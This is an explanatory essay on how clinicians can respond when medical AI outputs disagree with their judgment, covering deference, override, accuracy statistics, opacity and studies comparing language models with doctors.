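# How clinicians should act on the outputs of medical AI: deference, override and the principle of safety

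## What a medical AI system tells a clinician, and what the clinician can do with it

Medical AI systems are computer programs that take in data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a typed history, and return an output to help a clinician decide on a diagnosis or treatment. The output often matches what the clinician would have done anyway. When it does not, philosophers, lawyers and medical researchers give conflicting advice on how to act, though people on all sides appeal to patient safety. Some advise following the system if it is more accurate than the clinician. Others advise leaving the final decision to the clinician, consulting a second clinician, or weighing the output alongside the other evidence.

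*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case drafted with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small subsegmental pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the small arteries of the lung. Untreated acute pulmonary embolism has a mortality of up to 30%. The standard treatment is anticoagulant drugs such as heparin, which keep clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding, especially in a patient like this one. Clots this small may not always need treatment. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave room for the physician's discretion.

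In this hypothetical case, the hospital uses an AI system called PE-TER to recommend treatment for pulmonary embolism. It can recommend monitoring without drugs, full-dose anticoagulation, a short course with a lower bleeding risk, or drugs that dissolve the clot. It performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years. For this patient, PE-TER recommends full-dose anticoagulation. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs because the patient seems stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues knew of several real AI systems that help diagnose pulmonary embolism, but none that recommends a treatment afterwards.

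### Kinds of output

The simplest output is a label. EchoGo Pro, a system that reads stress echocardiograms (ultrasound images of the heart before and during exertion), estimates the probability of coronary artery disease but reports only "high risk" or "low risk". It can also reject the images as too poor to read. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) analysed trial data on 854 patients and found that the system had rejected the scans of 222, so the cardiologist had no AI reading for about a quarter of the patients. Among the rest, the system and the cardiologist agreed in 512 cases and disagreed in 113.

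A risk score gives the number that a label omits, such as a 12% chance of dying in hospital. A ranked list puts several diagnoses or treatments in order, and a treatment recommendation names one thing to do. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, return free text that can mix all of these, so the clinician may have to work out which sentence is the advice. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, favour outputs that do not include a recommendation. Their example is a diabetes system that predicts blood results or heart attack risk under each treatment and leaves the choice to doctor and patient.

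A medical AI system can present the same calculation to clinicians in different forms. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system finds past patients similar to the current one, estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and ranks the combinations. Some physicians saw only the top-ranked combination, others saw the best two or three, and another group saw only the worst ones, as options to avoid.

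An AI output that mentions a treatment, even in passing, may lead clinicians to consider it even if they haven't decided to trust the output. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while working through sepsis cases with different AI displays. In one case, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who worked without AI. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

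### Why a diagnosis is easier to score than a treatment

Pozzi and Jongsma give a second example in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 68-year-old patient has symptoms that could come from the heart or from a less urgent gut problem. The system outputs a high probability of a cardiac event and a recommendation to admit the patient, but the physician suspects a gut problem and recommends outpatient follow-up. Further cardiac tests could settle much of this disagreement, because the output can be checked against the actual condition of the patient's heart.

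No test can settle the dispute between PE-TER and Dr Parker in the same way. If she monitors the patient and all goes well, nobody learns what anticoagulation would have done. If the patient takes full-dose anticoagulants and bleeds, treatment may still have been the better decision. Two doctors who agree on every probability can also disagree about how bad a bleed is compared with a growing clot. Pozzi and colleagues therefore use "performance" for PE-TER and "accuracy" only for diagnoses.

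Researchers can estimate the quality of a system's recommendations indirectly, but different methods can give conflicting results. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate how well the sepsis system's recommendations would have done, giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendations. Overall, the system scored 2.97 points higher than the original clinicians on a scale that combines final outcomes with changes in severity (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients whose viable treatments varied widely, the difference was −1.43 (interval −4.21 to 1.83), which doesn't establish whether the system was better or worse for them. The team then had five sepsis experts grade every possible treatment in a set of complex cases. By those grades, a physician who always took the system's top recommendation would have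 chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI.

A panel's grade is still an opinion. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, object that developers and evaluators too often treat opinions and guidelines as the truth about treatments, which makes it hard even to recognise a system that is better than any human expert. They call for far more use of data on real patients' outcomes. The problem also applies to diagnostic systems. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a diagnosis generally affects health only through the treatment decisions that follow it. A correct and informative output can therefore be worth little if it changes no treatment.

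### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Neither figure answers the question a clinician has on seeing an alarm, which is how likely this patient is to have the disease. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the proportion of patients who have it, then:

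positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Take a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and give it 10,000 patients.

| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 69.2% |
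| Negative predictive value (share of cleared patients who are healthy) | 99.9% | 97.3% |

Eleven of every twelve alarms in the left-hand column are false, although the system is equally good in both columns. A clinician who knows only that a system is "90% accurate" therefore cannot tell how likely its alarm is to be correct for a particular patient.

Risk scores also need to be checked for calibration. A score is well calibrated if, among patients the system scores at 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. A system that doubled every risk would still rank patients in the right order, but a clinician who treats everyone above a fixed probability would treat too many patients.

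### Opacity

None of these figures shows how the system arrived at a particular output. A system is opaque when no user can follow how it gets from input to output. Many diagnostic systems use deep learning, in which a network adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit past examples. Brown and Yamoah (2026) note in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that even the developers may be unable to interpret what happens inside. Dr Parker cannot find out how much weight PE-TER gave to the earlier bleeding, and Pozzi and colleagues add that this becomes harder the more types of evidence such a system can process. Dr Parker also may not know whose data the developers used. Lawton and colleagues imagine a clinician who is unaware that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Some software generates explanations after the fact, but Pozzi and colleagues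 cite research suggesting that these may not improve understanding and can create a false sense of justification. Anyone with enough confirmed cases can still test an opaque system by counting its errors, but the count does not show whether the output for today's patient is wrong.

### Who is right, and who can tell

A yes-or-no diagnosis has four possible outcomes: the clinician and the system are both right, only the system is right, only the clinician is right, or both are wrong. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives counts from a study in which 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI system that explained its diagnoses. The table totals these counts across 1,508 readings.

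| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 853 (58 ended wrong) | 359 (160 ended wrong) |
| System wrong | 146 (64 ended wrong) | 150 (131 ended wrong) |

Rosenbacke (2025) names three of the ways a clinician can end up wrong. In a true conflict error, a mistaken clinician does not follow correct advice, which happened 160 times here. In a false conflict error, which happened in 64 readings, an incorrect output persuades a clinician to give up a correct diagnosis. In a false confirmation error, the system's output matches the clinician's wrong diagnosis.

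During the consultation, the physician doesn't have this table and can see only whether the output matches her own view. In this study, the physician and the system agreed in 1,003 readings, and both were wrong in about one in seven of these. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes such cases as exceedingly difficult to detect, which is plausible because a match gives the clinician no reason to look again. The physician and the system disagreed in 505 readings, and the system was right in 359 of them.

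That proportion does not carry over to other systems. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially differed from the system in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and the system was right in at least 379 of them. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, reports the opposite. When most of the radiologists contradicted the system, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. The two results are not quite comparable, because the second uses the majority view of several radiologists rather than the view of a single doctor. Still, a clinician needs to know the particular system's record on patients like hers before she can infer much about who is mistaken when she and the system disagree.

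Treatment decisions fit the four boxes less neatly because, when there are more than two options, the clinician and the system can disagree and both be wrong. For example, a short course of anticoagulants might suit the 75-year-old better than either full-dose treatment or none, in which case PE-TER and Dr Parker were each partly right.

### What the clinician can do

Lawton and colleagues describe a standard model in which the clinician either accepts the recommendation unchanged or replaces it with her own decision. Dr Parker has more options. She can follow PE-TER and give the full dose. This is deference only if she adopts the output because of the system's standing, rather than because she has reviewed the case again and now agrees. She can also override PE-TER by rejecting the recommendation and keeping to monitoring.

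She can also adjust her decision. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that PE-TER's output might lead her to prescribe the short course. They do not count this as overruling the system, since without the output she would have given no drugs. Physicians seem to make such adjustments in practice. In the experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, when the sepsis system's single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a plan one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% among physicians without AI. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but the neighbouring plans were far more often optimal than plans further away.

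The remaining responses delay the choice. Dr Parker can gather more evidence by repeating a test or going through the patient's history again. She can ask a colleague, or she can hold back treatment until the diagnosis is clearer. For her, waiting looks almost the same as the plan she already preferred, so it is hardly a neutral response to the disagreement. All three take time, and treatment for pulmonary embolism works only if it comes promptly.

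Mahdavi and colleagues asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis. Most often, they said they would order further investigations. Many would seek a second opinion or review the patient's wider data, and a few would repeat tests or do nothing. On average, they wanted to be 69% confident in their own diagnosis to take no further action when they had found disease and the tool had not, and 65% confident in the reverse case. The questions were about AI tools in general, and the same doctors may act differently in a busy clinic.

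### Where clinicians meet these outputs now

Hospitals already widely use AI to flag abnormalities in medical images, transcribe consultations and schedule appointments, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Of 61 cardiologists, 33 reported using AI tools in cardiac care, and 23 used decision-support software. Diagnostic suggestions can also arrive while the patient is still talking. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw them live, and the suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations. Usually a clinician is kept in the loop, which means they must review the output before it affects a patient. Lawton and colleagues cite guidance from the National Health Service in England that requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision.

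Some systems operate without that review. Brown and Yamoah describe software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can run where no trained reader is on site, so patients may receive a classification before a radiologist or clinical officer has looked at the image. In Ghana, telephone companies and digital health platforms offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care. For some users, this advice may be their first triage, and no clinician is involved who could disagree with it.

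Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions. Under the plan described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 190 common drugs for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system renews prescriptions on its own and refers uncertain cases to a physician. In March 2026, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt. As of July, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

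## The case for following the more accurate system

The simplest advice for a clinician who disagrees with a medical AI system is to accept its output if it is right more often than she is, and otherwise to keep her own judgment. Philosophers have discussed this advice since about 2020, mostly with reservations. In August 2026, four authors went further and argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that doctors who correct a better system are likely to make care worse.

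### A duty to follow the better source

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, compare deferring to an AI system with deferring to a specialist. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist in reading such scans, because the specialist knows more about the field and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in the same respects, the specialist should likewise align her verdict with the system's output. Bjerring and Busch call this an epistemic obligation, meaning a duty about what to believe, and they think it brings a professional duty with it.

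The obligation holds only "everything being equal". Bjerring and Busch say it might be outweighed if medical judgment includes practical know-how that nobody can build into software, or if patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted care, but they leave both questions for others. They also assume that the system is superior without trying to prove it. When they wrote, researchers had trouble reproducing machine-learning results, the field had no standard measures of performance, and developers did not have to publish their systems' failures. Their argument therefore applies only if the system is better than the clinician, which she has to establish by other means.

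Bjerring and Busch mainly aim to show what would be lost if clinicians followed the system. In patient-centred medicine, clinician and patient share information, deliberate together and reach a common understanding of what to do. A clinician who follows an opaque system can pass on its recommendation but not the reasons for it, which leaves the patient little to deliberate about. Bjerring and Busch conclude that a clinician who meets her epistemic obligation to follow the more accurate system will violate central ideals of patient-centred medicine, but they do not say whether the obligation or the ideals should take priority.

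This argument does not apply to Dr Parker's case, because PE-TER performs only about as well as human clinicians. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, discuss a closer case. A dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. The dermatologist cannot see how the algorithm reached its result, so she struggles to decide how much weight to give it. In a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, Grote and Berens write that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", since the developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several expert clinicians.

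An algorithm that reproduces the majority verdict of several doctors can be more accurate than any one of them. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. But real doctors share textbooks and training, so they also share mistakes, and the algorithm would learn those too. Equal confidence is also poor evidence that a doctor and an algorithm are equally accurate, unless both are well calibrated. Grote and Berens are themselves wary of deference. They warn that the gain in accuracy comes with opacity, and that the resulting uncertainty may undermine clinicians' epistemic authority.

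### Setting one's own reasons aside

A clinician who follows a more accurate system might add its output to her own evidence and give it a lot of weight, or she might let it replace her own evidence. The philosophers Linda Zagzebski and Arnon Keren defend replacement when the source is a human authority, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out how their view would apply to AI.

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless because its colour and border are even, but a more reliable system classifies it as a melanoma. On the replacement view, she should stop counting the colour and border as reasons for her verdict. The system has already judged the same image, so weighing those features again would let her less reliable reading of them back into the decision. Lange traces this reasoning to the track-record argument of Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an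 authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its view, and any compromise between its view and yours will lower your accuracy towards your own level.

Lange borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Roughly, a source is an epistemic authority for a person in some domain if it is in a much better position to know, the person believes this, and it can and will help her reach the truth. Authority in this sense is relative to the person, so the same system might be an authority for a junior doctor but not for her consultant. Bjerring and Busch discuss a similar suggestion, that junior clinicians with less information about the patient may have a stronger obligation to accept the output.

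Lange himself rejects replacing the clinician's reasons entirely with the system's output and wants the output to count alongside them. He objects that no authority considers everything, and that an AI system's impressive record can lead users to assume wrongly that it has already considered their reasons. A human expert may hesitate or give a muddled explanation, which warns the listener, but an opaque system gives no such warning. It also gives the clinician no reasons to replace the ones she gives up, so she comes to depend on it without understanding the patient any better.

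A defender of replacement can reply that if the clinician's extra reasons were worth much, the record would show her often being right when she disagreed with the system. Long before modern AI, psychologists began collecting evidence on whether clinicians are right in such cases.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of trained professionals with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did as well as the professionals or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) examined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals did substantially better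 in 6% to 16%.

One likely reason for the formulas' advantage is that they weigh facts according to past outcomes and give the same answer whenever they receive the same facts, while a tired doctor may weigh those facts differently from one day to the next. But the advantage was often small, and in many studies neither method was clearly better. Most of the formulas were also simple enough for a clinician to read every weight, so the research supports trust in statistical prediction more directly than trust in opaque systems. Meehl also allowed exceptions for rare, decisive facts that a formula leaves out.

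### What happens in the disagreements

Suppose a system and a clinician each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, such as whether a lesion is malignant. The system is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 80%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 |
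| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The system and the clinician disagree about 260 patients. The system is right in 180 of these cases and the clinician in the other 80, so the clinician is right in 31% of disagreements. If she always follows the system, 900 patients get the correct answer, compared with 800 if she always follows her own view.

She might do better than 900 by choosing her overrides well. Each correct override adds one correct answer to the 900 and each mistaken one takes one away:

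correct answers = 900 + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

Her overrides therefore help only if more than half of them are correct. If she overrides in 100 of the 260 cases and is right in 60, the total rises to 920. If she chooses the 100 at random, she will be right in about 31 and the total falls to about 862. She can improve on the system even if she is no more accurate than it is, provided she can recognise the cases in which it has probably failed. This count gives all errors equal weight, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are not equally serious.

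In practice, the doctor's and the system's errors are rarely independent. A blurred scan or an unusual lesion is hard for both, and a system that learned from doctors' labels will repeat some of the doctors' mistakes. In the next table, the accuracies stay at 90% and 80%, and only the number of patients whom both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | System right | Clinician right | Clinician's share |
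|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| 20 (independent) | 260 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 60 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 22% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The more the clinician's errors overlap with the system's, the less often the two disagree and the less likely she is to be right when they do. In the last row, she makes every mistake that the system makes and 100 more, so no override could help. The system is always right in 100 more disagreements than the clinician is, because that gap depends only on the difference between their accuracies. Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring, since more of the shared answers are wrong.

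The melanoma study that Wies and colleagues tabulated fits this pattern. The system and the physician were both wrong at first in 150 of the 1,508 readings, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been independent. Always following the system would have produced 1,212 correct diagnoses. The physicians, who made the final decisions themselves, got 1,095 right.

If the system and the clinician are equally accurate, the count favors neither. When both are right in 85% of cases, for example, each is right in half of their disagreements, however much their errors overlap. Grote and Berens's dermatologist would then need another reason to defer.

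### How current systems compare with doctors

The calculation depends on who is more accurate, and recent comparisons mostly favour AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies in its supplement. The table below gives one main result from each, and the result for doctors using the AI where the supplement includes one.

| Task | AI system | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
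|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning in 6 written cases (50 doctors, 2024) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing what to do next in 5 written cases (92 doctors, 2025) | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Naming the diagnosis among ten guesses in 302 published cases (20 doctors, 2025) | PaLM 2, adapted | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Naming it among three guesses after a text chat with a patient actor (20 doctors, 2025) | PaLM 2, adapted | 76% | – | 90% |
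| The same with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents (19 doctors, 2026) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | – | 80% |
| Giving an appropriate plan at a patient actor's first visit (21 doctors, 2026) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, adapted | 72% | – | 95% |
| Diagnosis in a simulated emergency department using old hospital records (10 doctors, 2026) | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 78.1% | – | 87.8% |
| Exact or near diagnosis from the notes of real emergency patients at triage (2026) | o1 | 55.3% | – | 67.1% |

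The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared between rows. All eight studies tested large language models, and their developers have since released newer ones. Nearly all of the studies used written cases, actors or simulations.

The emergency study in the last row comes closest to the position of a clinician who receives a second opinion. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first released it as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The model and two experienced physicians listed likely diagnoses for randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment and on admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and more than 80% of the time they said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or a machine.

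The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 patients. At triage, according to the medical news service epocrates, the model found the exact or a close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the two physicians in 50.0% and 55.3%. The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients (51 against 42), all from one hospital. In the preprint, which has 79 cases, this lead shrank from 11 percentage points at triage to 4 at admission, when more information was available. A clinician who has examined the patient and seen the test results has less reason to defer to the model than one who has read only the triage note.

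Some other results from the same project are weaker than they look. On six diagnostic cases in the preprint, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources, but the estimated difference has a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9 points, so chance could explain it. The model also scored far higher than the doctors on five cases about managing patients, but the doctors' scores came from an earlier study, and two new graders marked the model's answers. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd, argues that this gap does not cleanly show that the model was better than the doctors.

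### Whether doctors make a better system worse

In three rows of the table, researchers also tested doctors who could use the AI. These doctors did better than doctors without it, but in two of the three rows they did clearly worse than the AI alone. In the third, the gap between them and the AI alone was 0.7 points.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a *JAMA* essay, the oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla draw on results like these. They argue that where AI alone consistently beats doctors alone, it also beats doctors and AI working together, because the doctors' corrections introduce more errors than they remove. As AI improves, they write, "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care" (quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). They expect autonomous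 AI in some clinical work by 2030. They call their conclusion, that AI alone may soon do better at five basic cognitive tasks of medicine, "unsettling but seems probable" (quoted in epocrates). Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company (EMARKETER, *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*).

The arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose the system improves from 90% to 98% accuracy while the clinician stays at 80%, again with independent errors. Among 1,000 patients, they now disagree about 212, and the clinician is right about only 16 of those, or 7.5%. These numbers fit Emanuel's remark to Chief Healthcare Executive that doctors are likely to make more mistakes in overruling AI. But overrides don't have to lower accuracy. A doctor who overrode the system only 20 times and was right in 12 would raise accuracy slightly.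 Whether doctors generally lower it depends on how well they choose their overrides, and three trials with written cases cannot settle that for medicine as a whole.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler defend the claim at more length in a reply that the physician Robert Wachter published in his newsletter. Wachter (2026) agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* that AI will often beat doctors once someone has assembled the relevant facts. He had doubted that AI could get those facts from patients, who often don't know which symptoms matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and could describe "the worst headache" of a person's life as merely a bad one.

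Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main evidence is a study of 461 patient visits. An AI system questioned the patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, and physicians then saw the patients with the recommendations available. By their account, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the system's. This is stronger evidence than written cases can give, because the patients were real and the system collected its own information. The study is less clear about overrides, because physicians may not have read the recommendations, in which case they did not override them. Wachter still thinks the argument neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and expects patients to keep valuing that work.

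### An average and a particular patient

A system that is right 90% of the time where its developers tested it may be less accurate in another hospital with different scanners and patients. If its accuracy there falls to 75%, the clinician's stays at 80%, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree on 350 of every 1,000 patients, and the clinician will be right in 200 of those cases. A clinician who follows the more accurate source would then keep her own judgment when they disagree.

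Defenders of deference can accept all this, since the obligation Bjerring and Busch describe applies only to a system that is superior, which the hospital has to check. It does not need an enormous study, because only the cases where the system and the clinicians disagree can show which is more accurate. If the hospital followed up 50 disagreements until the diagnosis was certain and the system was right in 35, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%, which is enough to conclude that the system is usually right when they disagree. For a rare kind of patient, though, collecting 50 such cases could take years.

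The clinician may also know more about the patient than the system does. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal disease in which a system had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap between the system and clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes. But the feeling that a patient is an exception is a prediction, and a clinician who has never counted how often such feelings were right cannot assume that they are better than the average.

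Even if the averages hold exactly, the system's advantage may be confined to one of the two kinds of disagreement among the 260. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 1% have the disease and the system has 90% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the clinician has 80% for both, and that the clinician's errors are independent of the system's among the sick and among the healthy.

| | Cases | System right |
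|---|---|---|
| System says disease, clinician says healthy | 810 | 18 (2.2%) |
| System says healthy, clinician says disease | 1,790 | 1,782 (99.6%) |

The system is still right in 1,800 of the 2,600 disagreements, the same 69% as before. But when it raises an alarm that the clinician rejects, it is nearly always wrong, because the disease is so rare. A clinician who wanted only to be right as often as possible should override all of those alarms and follow the system in every other disagreement. Those overrides would miss 18 sick patients, and the harm of missing them may be a good reason to investigate the alarms anyway, but the system's higher accuracy is not.

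### Inflated claims

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, pointed out that classifying well-labelled images is a different task from diagnosing patients as they come in, and that most comparisons of AI with doctors at the time used seriously flawed methods. Drogt and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, complain that claims that AI outperforms doctors are often vague about the task and the setting and go beyond the evidence.

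The newer studies address some of these problems because they include doctors' results, and several use randomisation or blind scoring. Publicity about the research has improved more slowly. A press release for the *Science* paper said that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the AI's task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage anyone's care. The paper's title no longer included the word "superhuman" when it appeared in *Science*.

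A high score on one test is also weak evidence of a system's safety on another. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a benchmark called NOHARM, in which specialists rated possible responses to 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. In up to 22.2% of cases, the 31 language models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on existing tests of medical knowledge.

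Doctors' track records deserve the same scrutiny as those of AI systems. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite research estimating that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. If a system's accuracy has been overstated, a clinician has reason to lower her estimate of it, but that does not show that she is more accurate than the system. She needs a fair comparison of the two on the task in front of her, and for many tasks nobody has made one.

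### Performance and expertise

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object to the argument even when the system's greater accuracy is undisputed. In their view, an expert must understand a field and have the intellectual abilities to work in it. An AI system has neither the understanding nor the abilities, however accurate its predictions, so clinicians have no duty to treat it as they would a senior colleague. They think a clinician who has learned to use a system well can form a kind of joint expert with it, and that any duty to defer is owed to this partnership.

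Lange's discussion suggests a reply based on the view, held by some philosophers, that an authority need only be in a better position to supply the truth. Others think it must hold beliefs and be able to give reasons. Doctors already rely on the first view when they act on a blood test, since the machine that analyses the blood understands nothing. If the only question is whether a mole is malignant, a reliable answer is valuable even if it comes from a system that understands nothing.

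Understanding matters more when the clinician has to notice that a patient is unlike those the system learned from, or justify a choice. Pozzi and colleagues stress that clinicians are accountable to patients and must be able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment. The objection is therefore weak against following a well-tested melanoma classifier and much stronger against following PE-TER. If Dr Parker gives full-dose anticoagulants and the patient bleeds, she will have to explain why she thought the risk was worth taking, and PE-TER's good record can be only part of her explanation.

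## The case for leaving the last word to the clinician

Many doctors, professional bodies and governments hold that a clinician should always be able to overrule a medical AI system, however good its record. This view leaves open how often she should do so. Dr Parker could keep the last word and still follow PE-TER every time. But a hospital that accepts the view cannot let a system act against a clinician's judgment, even if Emanuel and his co-authors are right that doctors' corrections usually make care worse. Defenders of the view therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on clinicians being more accurate. They have appealed to the kind of knowledge medicine seeks, to the values that go into a decision, and to the patient's need for someone who can answer for that decision.

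### Correlations and causes

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that an AI system cannot be an epistemic authority in medicine because it does not use medicine's method. They start from Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor has authority with patients because she knows how to carry out a good form of inquiry. She can tell a patient what counts as a good reason for a belief, how strong the evidence is and how to investigate a question. The patient uses this help to reach her own view, whereas on Zagzebski's account she would replace her beliefs with the doctor's.

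According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou, medicine derives hypotheses from theory and tests them against experience to find causes. Machine learning starts from large amounts of data and looks for correlations, without needing any prior understanding of the disease. The patterns it finds may not hold outside the setting the data came from, and the model cannot check its outputs against anything beyond itself. They conclude that as long as the aim of medicine is to explain why something is so, AI should "submit to the epistemic authority of medical practice" and serve as one of the doctor's tools.

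*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The correlation was real, but it arose because doctors had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

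The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that much accepted medicine is as poorly understood as AI. Lithium, for example, works as a mood stabiliser, although nobody fully understands why. Kerasidou and Kerasidou report him as arguing that doctors' recommendations can also rest on associations that no theory explains, and can be as opaque as an AI's. London thinks the ability to explain a result should matter less than the ability to produce it.

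Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on causal theories. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. Sixty-three patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close the gaps in its causal knowledge, for instance through randomised trials, rather than merely accepting them. They add that if something works, that is a pragmatic reason to use it but does not show that it is true. But the example of trials supports London's argument at least as much as theirs. A randomised trial can show that lithium causes improvement without showing how. Researchers can test an AI system the same way, by randomly assigning patients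 to care with or without it. A good result would show that using the system causes better outcomes, even if nobody could explain any of its outputs.

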